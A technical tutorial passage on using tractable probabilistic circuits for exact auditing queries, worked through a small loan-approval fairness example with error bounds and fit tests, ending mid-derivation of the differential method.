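# Exact probabilistic queries on tractable circuits as an auditing tool

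## Probabilistic circuits and what an auditor can ask of them

A probabilistic circuit represents a probability distribution as a network of additions and multiplications. Simple distributions, usually over one variable each, sit at the bottom. Sum and product nodes combine them, and the root at the top gives the probability of any combination of values given as input. For yes-or-no variables, a table with one row per combination doubles in length with every extra variable and has about 1.1 trillion rows at 40 variables. A circuit for the same distribution may be small enough to run on a laptop. If its structure meets two conditions, a computer can also calculate the exact total probability of billions of rows without adding them one by one.

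An auditor here is anyone who has to find out how a model behaves, such as a regulator or a lender's own compliance team. Auditors usually sample, running the model on many inputs and counting the outputs, or try to work out its behaviour from its weights. In an audit by query, the auditor writes the question as a probability or an expectation and computes it. For example, to check whether a lender approves low-income applicants less often in one group than in another, the auditor compares P(D=1 | S=1, X=0) with P(D=1 | S=0, X=0), where D is approval, S is the group and X is high income. The results have no sampling error, and a rare case takes no more computation than a common one. With sampling, getting a hundred examples of a one-in-a-million case takes about a hundred million draws.

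"Exact" means that the number is exact for the distribution in the circuit, apart from rounding error. If the audited model is itself a circuit, nothing more is needed. Often, though, the circuit models the people or inputs that a separate predictor scores (a population circuit), or imitates a larger model that nobody can query exactly (a surrogate circuit). If the imitation is bad, the exact answers are true of the imitation but may be wrong about the larger model. Peharz (2026) calls this "garbage in, garbage out" in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, a survey of the field by one of its main contributors.

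### Questions as queries

*Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020) sorts questions about a distribution into classes of query, because questions in the same class are hard in the same way. In its example of a commuter in Los Angeles, the probability of rain together with a traffic jam on Westwood Boulevard is a marginal query. Computing it requires summing over the variables left open, which are the time of day and the traffic on every other street. A conditional query gives the probability of one thing once another is known, and it is a ratio of two marginals. Moments and expected predictions also matter for auditing. A moment is the expectation of a power of a quantity, and the first two moments give its mean and variance. An expected prediction is the average output of a predictor over the unobserved features, given the observed ones.

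A model is tractable for a class of queries if a computer can answer every query in the class exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the model. Tractability therefore depends on the class of query. In a Bayesian network, a graph that shows which variables depend directly on which others, computing the probability of a complete assignment takes very little work. Computing marginals on the same network is #P-complete, so researchers don't expect an efficient general method to exist.

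Most modern generative models have the same problem, as Van den Broeck and Choi (2023) describe in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*. Generative adversarial networks produce samples but have no explicit formula for their probability. Variational autoencoders have a formula, but it contains an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Normalizing flows give the exact probability density of a complete input but, in general, not of a partial one. Approximation does not remove the problem either, since for graphical models even a rough approximation with a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard in the worst case.

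An ordinary classifier trained on loan files has a different limitation. It learns the probability of approval given a full application, but, as Peharz points out for classifiers in general, it can't be used to work out how some features depend on others with the label left out. That requires a joint model of all the variables, such as a circuit.

### The three kinds of node, and a loan model

An input node holds a simple distribution, such as P(X=1) = 0.3, which can be written as 0.3[X=1] + 0.7[X=0], where the indicator [X=1] equals 1 when X is 1 and 0 otherwise. An indicator alone can also be an input node. A product node multiplies the outputs of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A sum node multiplies each child's output by a nonnegative weight and adds the results. When the weights add up to 1, the sum is a mixture, like a population made up of two subpopulations in known proportions.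 The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on, so [X=1] has scope {X} and [X=1][Y=1] has scope {X, Y}.

Every later section uses the following loan model as its example, with invented numbers. S is the applicant's group, X is whether the applicant's income is high, and D is whether the loan is approved. Each variable is 0 or 1.

```
                    root: sum, scope {S, X, D}
                    /                        \
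                 0.4                          0.6
                 /                              \
      A: product {S, X, D}             B: product {S, X, D}
       |        |        |              |        |        |
    P(S=1)   P(X=1)   P(D=1)         P(S=1)   P(X=1)   P(D=1)
     0.8      0.3      0.2            0.3      0.7      0.9
```

With only three variables there is room to write out the whole distribution and check the circuit against it by hand.

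| S | X | D | 0.4 × A | 0.6 × B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0448 | 0.0126 | 0.0574 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0112 | 0.1134 | 0.1246 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0192 | 0.0294 | 0.0486 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0048 | 0.2646 | 0.2694 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1792 | 0.0054 | 0.1846 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0448 | 0.0486 | 0.0934 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0768 | 0.0126 | 0.0894 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0192 | 0.1134 | 0.1326 |

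Group, income and approval are independent within component A and within component B, but not in the mixture. Half of all applicants are in group 1 and 62% of all applicants get a loan, so under independence 31% would be in group 1 and get a loan. The table gives 22.6%. The sum node creates this dependence because A has a higher proportion of group 1 and a lower approval rate than B. One can think of A and B as two types of applicant that the file does not label, with shares 0.4 and 0.6.

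### Smooth and decomposable

A circuit is smooth if the children of each sum node have the same scope. It is decomposable if the children of each product node have disjoint scopes.

```
smooth:            0.4[X=1] + 0.6[X=0]            scopes {X} and {X}
not smooth:        0.5[X=1][Y=1] + 0.25[Y=0]      scopes {X, Y} and {Y}

decomposable:      [X=1] · [Y=1]                  scopes {X} and {Y}
not decomposable:  [X=1] · [X=0]                  scopes {X} and {X}
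```

The loan circuit is smooth because both children of its root have scope {S, X, D}, and it is decomposable because each product has one child per variable.

These two conditions let a computer do its summing at the bottom of the network. Suppose the auditor wants to sum out some variables z and keep others, y. At a sum node the order of addition makes no difference:

Σ_z [w₁C₁(y,z) + w₂C₂(y,z)] = w₁ Σ_z C₁(y,z) + w₂ Σ_z C₂(y,z).

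At a decomposable product node the variables to be summed divide into z₁, which only the first child depends on, and z₂, which only the second does. The sum then splits into two smaller ones:

Σ_z C₁(y₁,z₁) · C₂(y₂,z₂) = (Σ_z₁ C₁(y₁,z₁)) · (Σ_z₂ C₂(y₂,z₂)).

Repeating this all the way down leaves only sums over single input nodes, and those are trivial. For 0.3[X=1] + 0.7[X=0], summing over X gives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, which is also what the node returns if both indicators are set to 1. So to sum out a variable, the auditor sets all its indicators to 1 and evaluates the circuit once, from the inputs to the root. In the loan circuit, P(D=1) comes from setting the indicators of S and X to 1. A returns 0.2, B returns 0.9, and the root returns 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62, the same as adding up the four rows of the table with D=1. With 40 variables in place of three, a circuit of this shape has 82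 connections, and the pass costs one operation for each, against half a trillion rows to add up by hand. (The next section but one works through the full procedure, conditionals included.)

If a circuit doesn't meet the conditions, the pass still returns a number, which is dangerous because the number can be wrong. For example, the function 0.5[X=1][Y=1] + 0.25[Y=0] is not smooth. It is a proper distribution, giving 0.5 to (X=1, Y=1) and 0.25 each to (X=0, Y=0) and (X=1, Y=0), for a total of 1. But with every indicator set to 1, the pass returns 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The term 0.25[Y=0] does not depend on X, so the true total counts it once for each value of X, while the pass counts it only once.

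Multiplying the short term by ([X=1] + [X=0]) easily fixes this. The factor equals 1 for every actual value of X, so the distribution doesn't change. When both indicators are 1, the factor equals 2, and the pass now returns 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Choi and colleagues show that the same method makes any decomposable circuit over discrete variables smooth and increases its size at most quadratically. With continuous variables of unlimited range, the method can fail because the total may become infinite. Peharz still treats smoothness as close to cosmetic.

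A failure of decomposability is more serious. The function [X=1][X=0] is 0 for every input, since X cannot be both 1 and 0, so its true total is 0. With both indicators set to 1, however, the pass returns 1 × 1 = 1, because it sums the two factors separately and so counts the impossible combination of X=1 in one factor and X=0 in the other. With discrete variables and non-negative nodes, any error from a missing variable under a sum makes the result too low, and any error from a shared variable under a product makes it too high.

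An auditor can reliably check that a circuit is sound by going through its nodes once and comparing their scopes, which requires no data and no trust in the weights. Setting every indicator to 1 and getting a total of 1 is not enough, because the example [X=1][X=0] passes that test but is not a distribution.

A circuit that is not smooth and decomposable can still give the right marginals. For example, the product [X=1][X=1] is not decomposable, but it correctly returns 1 when X is summed out. Choi and colleagues prove, however, that a structure gives correct marginals by this pass for every choice of its parameters only if it is smooth and decomposable.

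Because computing marginals is so hard in general, some distributions that another kind of model can describe compactly have no small decomposable circuit, unless complexity classes collapse in a way few researchers expect. For those distributions, the pass still takes time linear in the size of the circuit, but the circuit may be exponentially large.

### Further conditions for harder questions

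Some questions need more structure. A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete input, at most one child of every sum node is non-zero.

```
deterministic:      0.5[S=1][X=1] + 0.5[S=0][X=0]    S and X rule out one child or both
not deterministic:  0.4·A + 0.6·B (the loan circuit)   at S=X=D=1, A = 0.048 and B = 0.189
```

Both components of the loan circuit are non-zero in all eight rows of the table, so the circuit is far from deterministic. This doesn't affect marginals, but it matters if the auditor wants the single most probable profile. The fast method for finding that profile replaces each sum with a maximum. On the loan circuit it returns 0.2646, the larger of 0.1792 and 0.2646, but the largest probability in the table is 0.2694. Here the method finds the right profile (group 0, high income, approved) with the wrong probability, and on other circuits it can get the profile wrong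 too. Determinism removes the error, because a sum with at most one non-zero term equals its maximum.

Other queries involve two circuits at once, such as a population circuit and a predictor. These depend on how the product nodes split their variables. A circuit is structured-decomposable if every product node splits its scope according to a single binary tree of the variables, called a vtree. Two circuits are compatible if product nodes with the same scope split it in the same way.

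```
structured-decomposable:  every product over {S, X, D} splits it into {S, X} and {D}
not:                      one product splits it into {S, X} and {D}, another into {S} and {X, D}

compatible:      circuit p splits {S, X} | {D},  circuit q splits {S, X} | {D}
not compatible:  circuit p splits {S, X} | {D},  circuit q splits {S} | {X, D}
```

The reason is that sums separate as before, now for a product of two circuits. If p is p₁(s,x)·p₂(d) and q is q₁(s,x)·q₂(d), then the sum of p·q over all three variables splits into one sum over s and x and another over d. If q is instead q₁(s)·q₂(x,d), the sum doesn't split, because p₁ links s to x and q₂ links x to d. For compatible circuits, the number of steps is at most about the product of the two sizes. The loan circuit is an easy case because A and B split everything down to single variables, so an auditor can group their children to fit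 any tree without changing any probability.

The results that Choi and colleagues collect give the following conditions for the questions an auditor of the loan model is likely to have.

| Question | Query | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| How many applicants are in group 1 and approved? | marginal | smooth, decomposable |
| How often do high-income applicants get a loan? | conditional | smooth, decomposable |
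| What are the mean and variance of a feature? | moments | smooth, decomposable |
| Which profile is most probable among refusals? | most probable state | smooth, decomposable, deterministic |
| What does a separate predictor output on average? | expected prediction | both circuits smooth, structured-decomposable and compatible |
| How far has this year's population moved from last year's? | Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are | as for expected prediction, and both deterministic |

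The list of queries is open-ended. In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, Vergari, Choi and colleagues build more complicated queries from operations on circuits, including the expected output of an ensemble of decision trees.

### Older names

Tractable models are much older than the word "circuit". Hidden Markov models and the tree-shaped distributions of Chow and Liu date from the 1960s. Adnan Darwiche described arithmetic circuits in 2003, in work on inference in Bayesian networks, and Peharz considers them probably the earliest models that clearly show the ideas above. Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced sum-product networks in 2011, and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams and cutset networks appeared in 2014. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted one syntax for all of these and gave them the common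 name "probabilistic circuits". Their 2020 manuscript remains the standard reference, although its web page still lists it as unpublished and "an incomplete work in progress".

Papers an auditor will need to read still use older terms. Work on sum-product networks calls smoothness "completeness", and *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) notes that some authors use "selective" to mean deterministic.

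## Getting a circuit to audit and checking that it fits

Before computing anything, an auditor needs a circuit and has to decide whether it will serve as the audited system, a population circuit, or a surrogate circuit. That choice determines what an exact answer describes.

### What an exact answer is about

Suppose a lender runs the loan circuit itself, computing P(D=1 | S, X) for each applicant. For someone in group 1 with low income, the circuit gives 0.0934 / 0.278, or 33.6%, which is exactly the score the lender's system produces. The overall approval rate of 62% is less reliable because it also depends on how many applicants of each kind the circuit expects. If the real applicants are richer than the circuit expects, the true rate will differ, although every individual score will still be correct.

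More often the lender uses a separate predictor, and the auditor builds a population circuit for the applicants. An exact answer then describes the predictor's average behaviour over the modelled population. Choi (2022) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making* that a postcode may reveal race in one population and be harmless in another, so the same predictor can be fair for one and unfair for the other. Choi concludes that group fairness guarantees are meaningful only if the distribution behind them captures the real data.

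An auditor can fit a surrogate circuit to another system, such as a language model. Its answers are exact only for the circuit itself, but the auditor can run the original system to produce as much training data as the budget allows. Some systems also give the exact probability of each output, so the auditor can measure how well the circuit imitates them.

Neural probabilistic circuits are a mixed case. In the design of Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, a neural network looks at an image and outputs probabilities for a few attributes, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A circuit over the attributes and the class turns them into a prediction:

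P(class | image) = Σ over attribute combinations of P_circuit(class | attributes) × P_network(colour | image) × P_network(shape | image) × …

An auditor can use the circuit to compute exactly how probable "no entry" is for a red circle with a slash, but not to check whether the network recognises a red circle in heavy rain. The formula also needs two assumptions, which Chen and colleagues consider mild: the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class, and they are independent of each other given the image. On German traffic signs, the combined model was as accurate as an ordinary neural network, at 99.9%. On a set of animal photographs, it reached at most 87.3%, against 93.4% for the ordinary network. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a later analysis, shows that under the independence assumption the model's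 resistance to manipulated images depends only on the network, not on the circuit.

### Compiling a circuit from another model

Some models can be converted into circuits exactly. The standard example is a Bayesian network of small treewidth. Treewidth measures how far the network's graph is from being a tree. When it is below a fixed limit, the conversion takes polynomial time and produces a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit.

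Choi uses a small network about paper reviewing. A submitted paper is good with probability 0.2, two reviewers judge it independently, and an area chair decides after seeing only the two verdicts. In the compiled circuit, the root is a sum with weights 0.2 and 0.8 for good and bad papers. Each branch contains another sum over the four possible pairs of verdicts, with weights such as 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for two positive reviews of a good paper. Four nodes at the bottom hold the chair's decision for each pair of verdicts, and both branches share them, which keeps the circuit small. One pass through the circuit gives a 16% chance of acceptance, the same as in the original network.

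The loan circuit is an even simpler example, compiled from a network in which an unlabelled type of applicant, A or B, separately influences group, income and approval.

A decision tree converts just as directly. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes a product of indicators, and the tree becomes the sum of these products, weighted by the outputs at the leaves. Take a tree that looks first at income X and then, for low incomes only, at whether the applicant has a job, E:

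f(X, E) = 0.9[X=1] + 0.6[X=0][E=1] + 0.2[X=0][E=0]

Only one term is non-zero for any applicant, so the circuit is deterministic. Multiplying the first term by ([E=1] + [E=0]) makes the circuit smooth. The function gives each applicant's probability of approval but not the probability that such an applicant occurs in the population, so the auditor still needs a population circuit.

A circuit can also be compiled from a probabilistic program, which is code that makes random choices. Compilers exist for programs whose random choices are all discrete. Leland and Choi (2025) mention such programs alongside Bayesian networks as models that researchers already compile into circuits, in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*.

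Compilation adds no error, but it preserves every error in the source model. If an expert guessed the reviewers' error rates badly, the circuit computes the exact consequences of those bad guesses. Compilation also doesn't remove the hardness of inference, because the circuit can grow exponentially with the source model's treewidth.

### Learning a circuit from data

When there is no model to compile, the auditor has to learn a circuit from records, which does introduce error. Learning the circuit means choosing its structure and setting its weights.

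Researchers usually set the weights to maximise the likelihood, the probability that the circuit gives to the training data. With a deterministic circuit and complete data, a formula gives the best weights directly. Otherwise many researchers use expectation-maximisation, which calculates the share of each record that each child of a sum node accounts for. In the loan circuit, component A accounts for 0.1792 / 0.1846 = 97% of a refused, low-income applicant from group 1. A's average share over all records becomes its new weight, and the procedure repeats. The standard version reads the whole dataset before each update. In *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, Liu and Van den Broeck (2025) derive a version that updates after each small batch. Because one batch may miss parts of the data, their version has a stronger penalty for moving away from the current distribution. On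 a collection of small images it converged faster and reached a higher likelihood than earlier methods, though they describe these results as preliminary.

The classic algorithm for learning a circuit's structure is LearnSPN, from 2013. As Sidheekh and Natarajan describe in their 2024 survey, it treats the data as a table and looks for groups of columns that are statistically independent, which it combines in a product node. Where it finds none, it clusters similar rows and combines the clusters in a sum node, weighting each by its share of the rows. It continues until only single columns remain. It can't undo an early mistake, a problem newer learners try to avoid.

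*SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) trains a transformer to write out circuits token by token, blocking every token that would break smoothness or decomposability. On NLTCS, a standard benchmark with 16 yes-or-no variables and about 16,000 training records, this closes 93% of the gap to LearnSPN, so it still fits slightly worse than a method thirteen years older. NLTCS is also one of the smallest datasets in common use. Its suite of 20 datasets goes up to 1,556 variables, according to *A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026).

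Results on ordinary tables of mixed numbers and categories are more encouraging. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 datasets to compare models that can both classify records and generate realistic ones. A probabilistic circuit was the best such model at the smallest computing budgets, but a pretrained tabular model, TabICL, overtook it at larger ones. On large tables, circuits and diffusion models generated the most realistic records. d'Hondt and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Scassola and co-workers in which a tree-structured circuit matched or beat diffusion models with a fraction of the computation.

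An auditor who trains several candidate structures should train all of them to the end before picking one. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) tested a pool of 15 structures, and the one with the best validation likelihood before training ended up 2.12 nats (natural-log units) per image behind the eventual best. This means it gave a typical image about one-eighth the probability that the eventual best did. In another pool, the ranking after two rounds of training correlated negatively with the final ranking.

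Some learners also gain fit by giving up exactness. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, let the weights of a sum node depend on the region in which the input falls. The regions have slanted borders that tie variables together, so the sums no longer split at the product nodes. To remedy this, they either compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds by fitting boxes inside and around each region, or restrict the regions to shapes that match how the product nodes split the variables. An auditor should therefore check that a learned circuit's weights are constants before trusting its marginals.

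### How misfit reaches an answer

None of these papers reports how wrong an answer can be, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The natural measure is the total variation distance t between the target distribution P and the circuit Q, which is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all complete assignments x. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.

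A marginal is the probability of an event, so a marginal from the circuit is off by at most t. The same goes for the probability of the most probable profile. For a conditional, let e be the evidence, a the outcome, and c = Q(a | e) the circuit's answer. A few lines of algebra give

P(e) · [Q(a | e) − P(a | e)] = (1 − c) · [Q(a, e) − P(a, e)] + c · [P(not a, e) − Q(not a, e)].

Each square bracket on the right is the gap between P and Q on one event, and lies between −t and t. The weights 1 − c and c add up to 1, so the right-hand side also lies between −t and t, and the conditional is off by at most t / P(e). Swapping P and Q gives the bound t / Q(e), which is more convenient because the auditor can compute Q(e) exactly.

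A quicker derivation bounds the errors in the numerator and denominator separately. It gives 2t / P(e), which is valid but twice as wide as necessary.

| t | Probability of evidence | Quick bound, 2t / P(e) | Sharper bound, t / P(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 (no information) | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 (no information) | 1 (no information) |

The sharper bound can't be improved. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of applicants and the lender approves half of them. A circuit that models everyone else correctly but has the lender approving the whole minority is only 0.01 from the true distribution in total variation, yet its approval rate for the minority is wrong by 50 percentage points.

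The groups in the loan circuit are large, so the margins are smaller. Low-income applicants from group 1 make up 27.8% of all applicants and have a 33.6% approval rate. With t = 0.01, the true rate lies within 3.6 points of that. Low-income applicants from group 0 make up 18.2% and have a 68.5% approval rate, with a margin of 5.5 points. A misfit of 0.01 is too small to account for the 35-point difference between the groups.

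Leland and Choi prove that no bound on t alone limits the error of every conditional probability, and that a small t does not limit relative error. For example, if the circuit gives a harmful event a probability of one in a million and t is 0.01, the true probability could be nearly one in a hundred. Exact queries on rare events take little compute, as the previous section explained, but a learned circuit's answers to them are the least reliable.

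Averaged over all possible evidence, with each case weighted by how often it occurs, the error of a conditional is at most 2t, because the small denominators cancel. The same factor of two appears in a bound that Chen and colleagues prove for neural probabilistic circuits. Under their two assumptions, the average error of the whole model is at most the error of the neural network plus twice the error of the circuit.

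### Why a likelihood score does not give t

Researchers usually report fit as the average log-likelihood on held-out data, meaning records that the learner never saw. With enough records, this average approaches

−H(P) − KL(P‖Q),

where H(P) is the entropy of the target, a measure of how unpredictable the data are in themselves, and KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the circuit. Only the second term measures misfit, and for real data nobody knows the first. A score of −6.0 nats per record may come from a perfect circuit on data with entropy 6.0, or from a circuit that is a full nat away on data with entropy 5.0. Comparing two circuits on the same data removes the entropy, so the scores do show which circuit is closer to the target, but they don't show how close it is.

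The situation improves when the auditor can compute P(x) for any x, as with a Bayesian network or a surrogate's original that reveals its probabilities. The auditor then draws samples from the original and averages log P(x) − log Q(x), which estimates the divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on t:

t ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2).

With this bound, guaranteeing t ≤ 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. A divergence of 0.1 nats guarantees only t ≤ 0.22, and at 2 nats or more the bound is useless. If the circuit gives probability zero to even one record that the original can produce, the divergence is infinite, although t may be tiny.

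With both probabilities available, the auditor can also estimate t directly. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (2016) describes the method for two Bayesian networks, and it works equally well for a circuit. Let A be the set of records that are more probable under P than under Q. Then t = P(A) − Q(A), and the auditor estimates P(A) and Q(A) as the fractions of samples from P and Q that belong to A. With a million samples from each distribution, the estimate is within 0.004 of the true t with at least 99% probability. Computing t exactly is intractable in general. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) proves that even deciding whether two Bayesian networks differ is NP-complete. For networks of small treewidth, *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) gives algorithms that approximate t to within a chosen percentage of its value.

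### Distributions that no small circuit fits

We can't expect every distribution to have a small circuit that approximates it well. Leland and Choi prove that finding a model with t below 1/4 and fast marginals is NP-hard in general, whether or not the model is a circuit.

The proof turns the hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution into a single marginal query. Given any formula over yes-or-no variables, it adds one more variable, Y, and spreads the probability evenly over all solutions of the formula, each with Y=1, and one fixed assignment with Y=0. If the formula has no solution, P(Y=1) is 0. If it has m ≥ 1 solutions, P(Y=1) is m / (m + 1), which is at least one half. A circuit with t below 1/4 would return less than 1/4 for Y=1 in the first case and more than 1/4 in the second. One quick pass through the circuit would therefore show whether the formula has a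 solution, so an efficient way of building such circuits would solve every problem in NP efficiently.

An auditor who insists on determinism in order to find the most probable profile may get a worse fit. Leland and Choi construct distributions over n² variables that a decomposable circuit of size polynomial in n represents exactly. Any circuit for them that is also deterministic, and has t below about 1/16, must be exponentially large in n. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

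These are worst cases built from logical formulas, and a table of loan applications may be far easier. But no theorem guarantees this, so the auditor has to test each circuit against data.

### Testing the fit

When the target is a real population, its probabilities are unknown, and tests can show a poor fit but cannot confirm a good one. Since t is the largest gap on any event, a clear gap on one event proves that t is at least that large. However many events are tested without finding a gap, the circuit could still be wrong on another.

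If every query concerns S, X and D, the circuit only has to be accurate on those three variables, even if it has 40. The distance between the circuit and the true distribution on those three can never exceed t, and the auditor can estimate it by comparing the circuit's eight-row table with frequencies in held-out files. The sample has to be large, because chance alone would make a perfect loan circuit look about 0.014 away from the data with 5,000 files, and about 0.003 away with 100,000. For a few variables and common groups, the held-out frequencies could answer the question without a circuit. The circuit is useful for combinations too rare or too numerous to count, but the check is weakest for those.

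A reasonable checklist has three tests:

- Compare subgroup marginals with held-out frequencies, starting with the groups that the audit will ask about. The loan circuit predicts that 9.34% of applicants are low-income, in group 1 and approved, or 467 out of 5,000. The standard error is about 0.4 points, so a count of 400 (8.0%) would be more than three standard errors too low and a clear sign of misfit. An auditor who checks a hundred subgroups should expect about five to be two standard errors off by luck. If the recorded decisions are themselves biased, a circuit can pass this test and reproduce the bias.
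- Refit on resampled data. The auditor draws as many records as the training set has, with replacement, learns the circuit again, repeats this perhaps 50 times and runs the audit query on every version. The spread of the answers shows how much they depend on which records happened to be in the training set. It does not reveal an error that every version shares, such as a structure too simple for the data.
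- Compare two structures, ideally from different learners. If their answers to a query differ by 10 points, at least one of them is off by 5 points or more. The same reasoning applies to the whole distribution: the auditor can estimate the total variation distance between the two circuits by sampling, and at least one of them must be half that distance or more from the truth. Ju automates the comparison by sampling many structures and using the variance of their answers as a measure of uncertainty. The sampler spreads its choices much more widely than Bayes' rule would, so the variance is only a rough guide. Agreement between structures is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two circuits trained on the same unrepresentative files can agree and both be wrong.

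## Computing marginal and conditional probabilities

Once the auditor has a circuit that fits well enough, one algorithm answers every marginal and conditional query. The loan circuit is small enough to work through by hand.

### The forward pass

To compute the probability of some evidence, such as D=1, the auditor takes three steps:

1. Set the inputs. For an observed variable, the indicator of the observed value is 1 and its other indicators are 0. For a variable outside the evidence, all indicators are 1.
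2. Evaluate the nodes from the bottom up, children before parents.
3. Read the value at the root, which is the probability of the evidence.

A conditional probability P(a | e) takes two passes, one with a and e together and one with e alone, and then a division. Four passes through the loan circuit answer the question about approval rates in the two groups:

| Evidence | Component A | Component B | Root: 0.4 × A + 0.6 × B |
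|---|---|---|---|
| D=1 | 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.62 |
| S=1 | 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| S=1, D=1 | 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.226 |
| S=0, D=1 | 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.394 |

So P(D=1 | S=1) = 0.226 / 0.5 = 0.452 and P(D=1 | S=0) = 0.394 / 0.5 = 0.788, a gap of 33.6 percentage points. Listing all eight states and adding up the ones that match each piece of evidence gives the same totals:

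| S, X, D | Probability | D=1 | S=1 | S=1, D=1 | S=0, D=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.0574 | | | | |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.1246 | 0.1246 | | | 0.1246 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.0486 | | | | |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.2694 | 0.2694 | | | 0.2694 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.1846 | | 0.1846 | | |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.0934 | 0.0934 | 0.0934 | 0.0934 | |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.0894 | | 0.0894 | | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.1326 | 0.1326 | 0.1326 | 0.1326 | |
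| Total | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.394 |

Ju notes that a pass takes time linear in the number of edges for any subset of the variables, so summing out 39 variables takes no longer than summing out one. Evidence often also removes part of the circuit from the computation. In *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations*, Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (2022) give a three-variable example where setting X₁=1 and X₂=0 leaves only 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.222 to compute.

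Finding the most probable values of some variables while summing out the rest is NP-hard, even on a smooth and decomposable circuit. An auditor can therefore check a given subgroup in one pass through the circuit, but has no equally fast way to find which subgroups to check.

### Conditioning the whole circuit

An auditor with many questions about the same group can build the conditioning into the circuit once. Peharz shows that the result is another circuit with the same structure. At each sum node, a child's new weight is its old weight times its value on the evidence, divided by the sum of these products over all the node's children. Given S=1, component A's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64 and B's becomes 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.36. The approval rate in group 1 is then 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.452, as before.

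Under the new weights, type A makes up 64% of group 1 but only 16% of group 0. Within a type, the approval rate doesn't depend on the group, so the difference in mix accounts for the whole approval gap (0.48 × 0.7 = 0.336). This explanation holds for the circuit but may not hold for the lender, because the loan files don't label applicants as type A or B.

### Ranges, sets and continuous variables

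Evidence can restrict a variable to a set of values. If the loan file had a region variable with five possible values, the auditor could ask about regions 2 and 4 together by setting their indicators to 1 and the other three to 0.

One pass through the circuit is enough when the evidence restricts each variable separately. The condition "high income or approved" doesn't do this, because whether a low income satisfies it depends on the decision. Its complement, "low income and not approved", does, so the probability is 1 − P(X=0, D=0) = 1 − 0.242 = 0.758. A condition such as "debts exceed income" has no such shortcut. In general, a complicated condition needs its own circuit, compatible with the one that represents the distribution.

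For a continuous variable, an input node might hold a normal distribution. It returns the density if the evidence is an exact value, the area under the curve if the evidence is an interval, and 1 if the variable is unobserved. Suppose X is now income in thousands, with mean 30 in component A, mean 50 in component B, and standard deviation 10 in both. For an income between 40 and 60, the input nodes return 0.157 in A and 0.683 in B, so the approval rate is

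(0.4 × 0.157 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.683 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.157 + 0.6 × 0.683) = 80.7%.

The probability that income is exactly 40 is zero, but the auditor can still condition on it by dividing one density by another. Because 40 lies halfway between the two means, both components have the same density there. An income of 40 therefore provides no information about the type, and the approval rate at that income equals the overall rate of 62%.

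Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre.

Some circuits use input nodes that cover several correlated variables with one multivariate normal distribution. Peharz gives the rules for querying these nodes. To marginalize out a variable, the auditor deletes its entries from the mean and the covariance matrix. Conditioning on exact values uses a standard formula. Computing the probability that several correlated variables fall within given intervals generally requires numerical integration, so the answer is no longer exact.

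### All single-variable answers from two passes

Given that a loan was approved, an auditor may want the probability of every value of every other variable. With 40 variables, computing these separately would take dozens of forward passes. Darwiche (2013) computes them all with one forward and one backward pass in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the online copy of a 2000 conference paper.

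The method treats the indicators as variables of a polynomial. Writing s₁ for [S=1], s₀ for [S=0] and so on, the loan circuit computes

F = 0.4 (0.8s₁ + 0.2s₀)(0.3x₁ + 0.7x₀)(0.2d₁ + 0.8d₀) + 0.6 (0.3s₁ + 0.7s₀)(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₀)(0.9d₁ + 0.1d₀).

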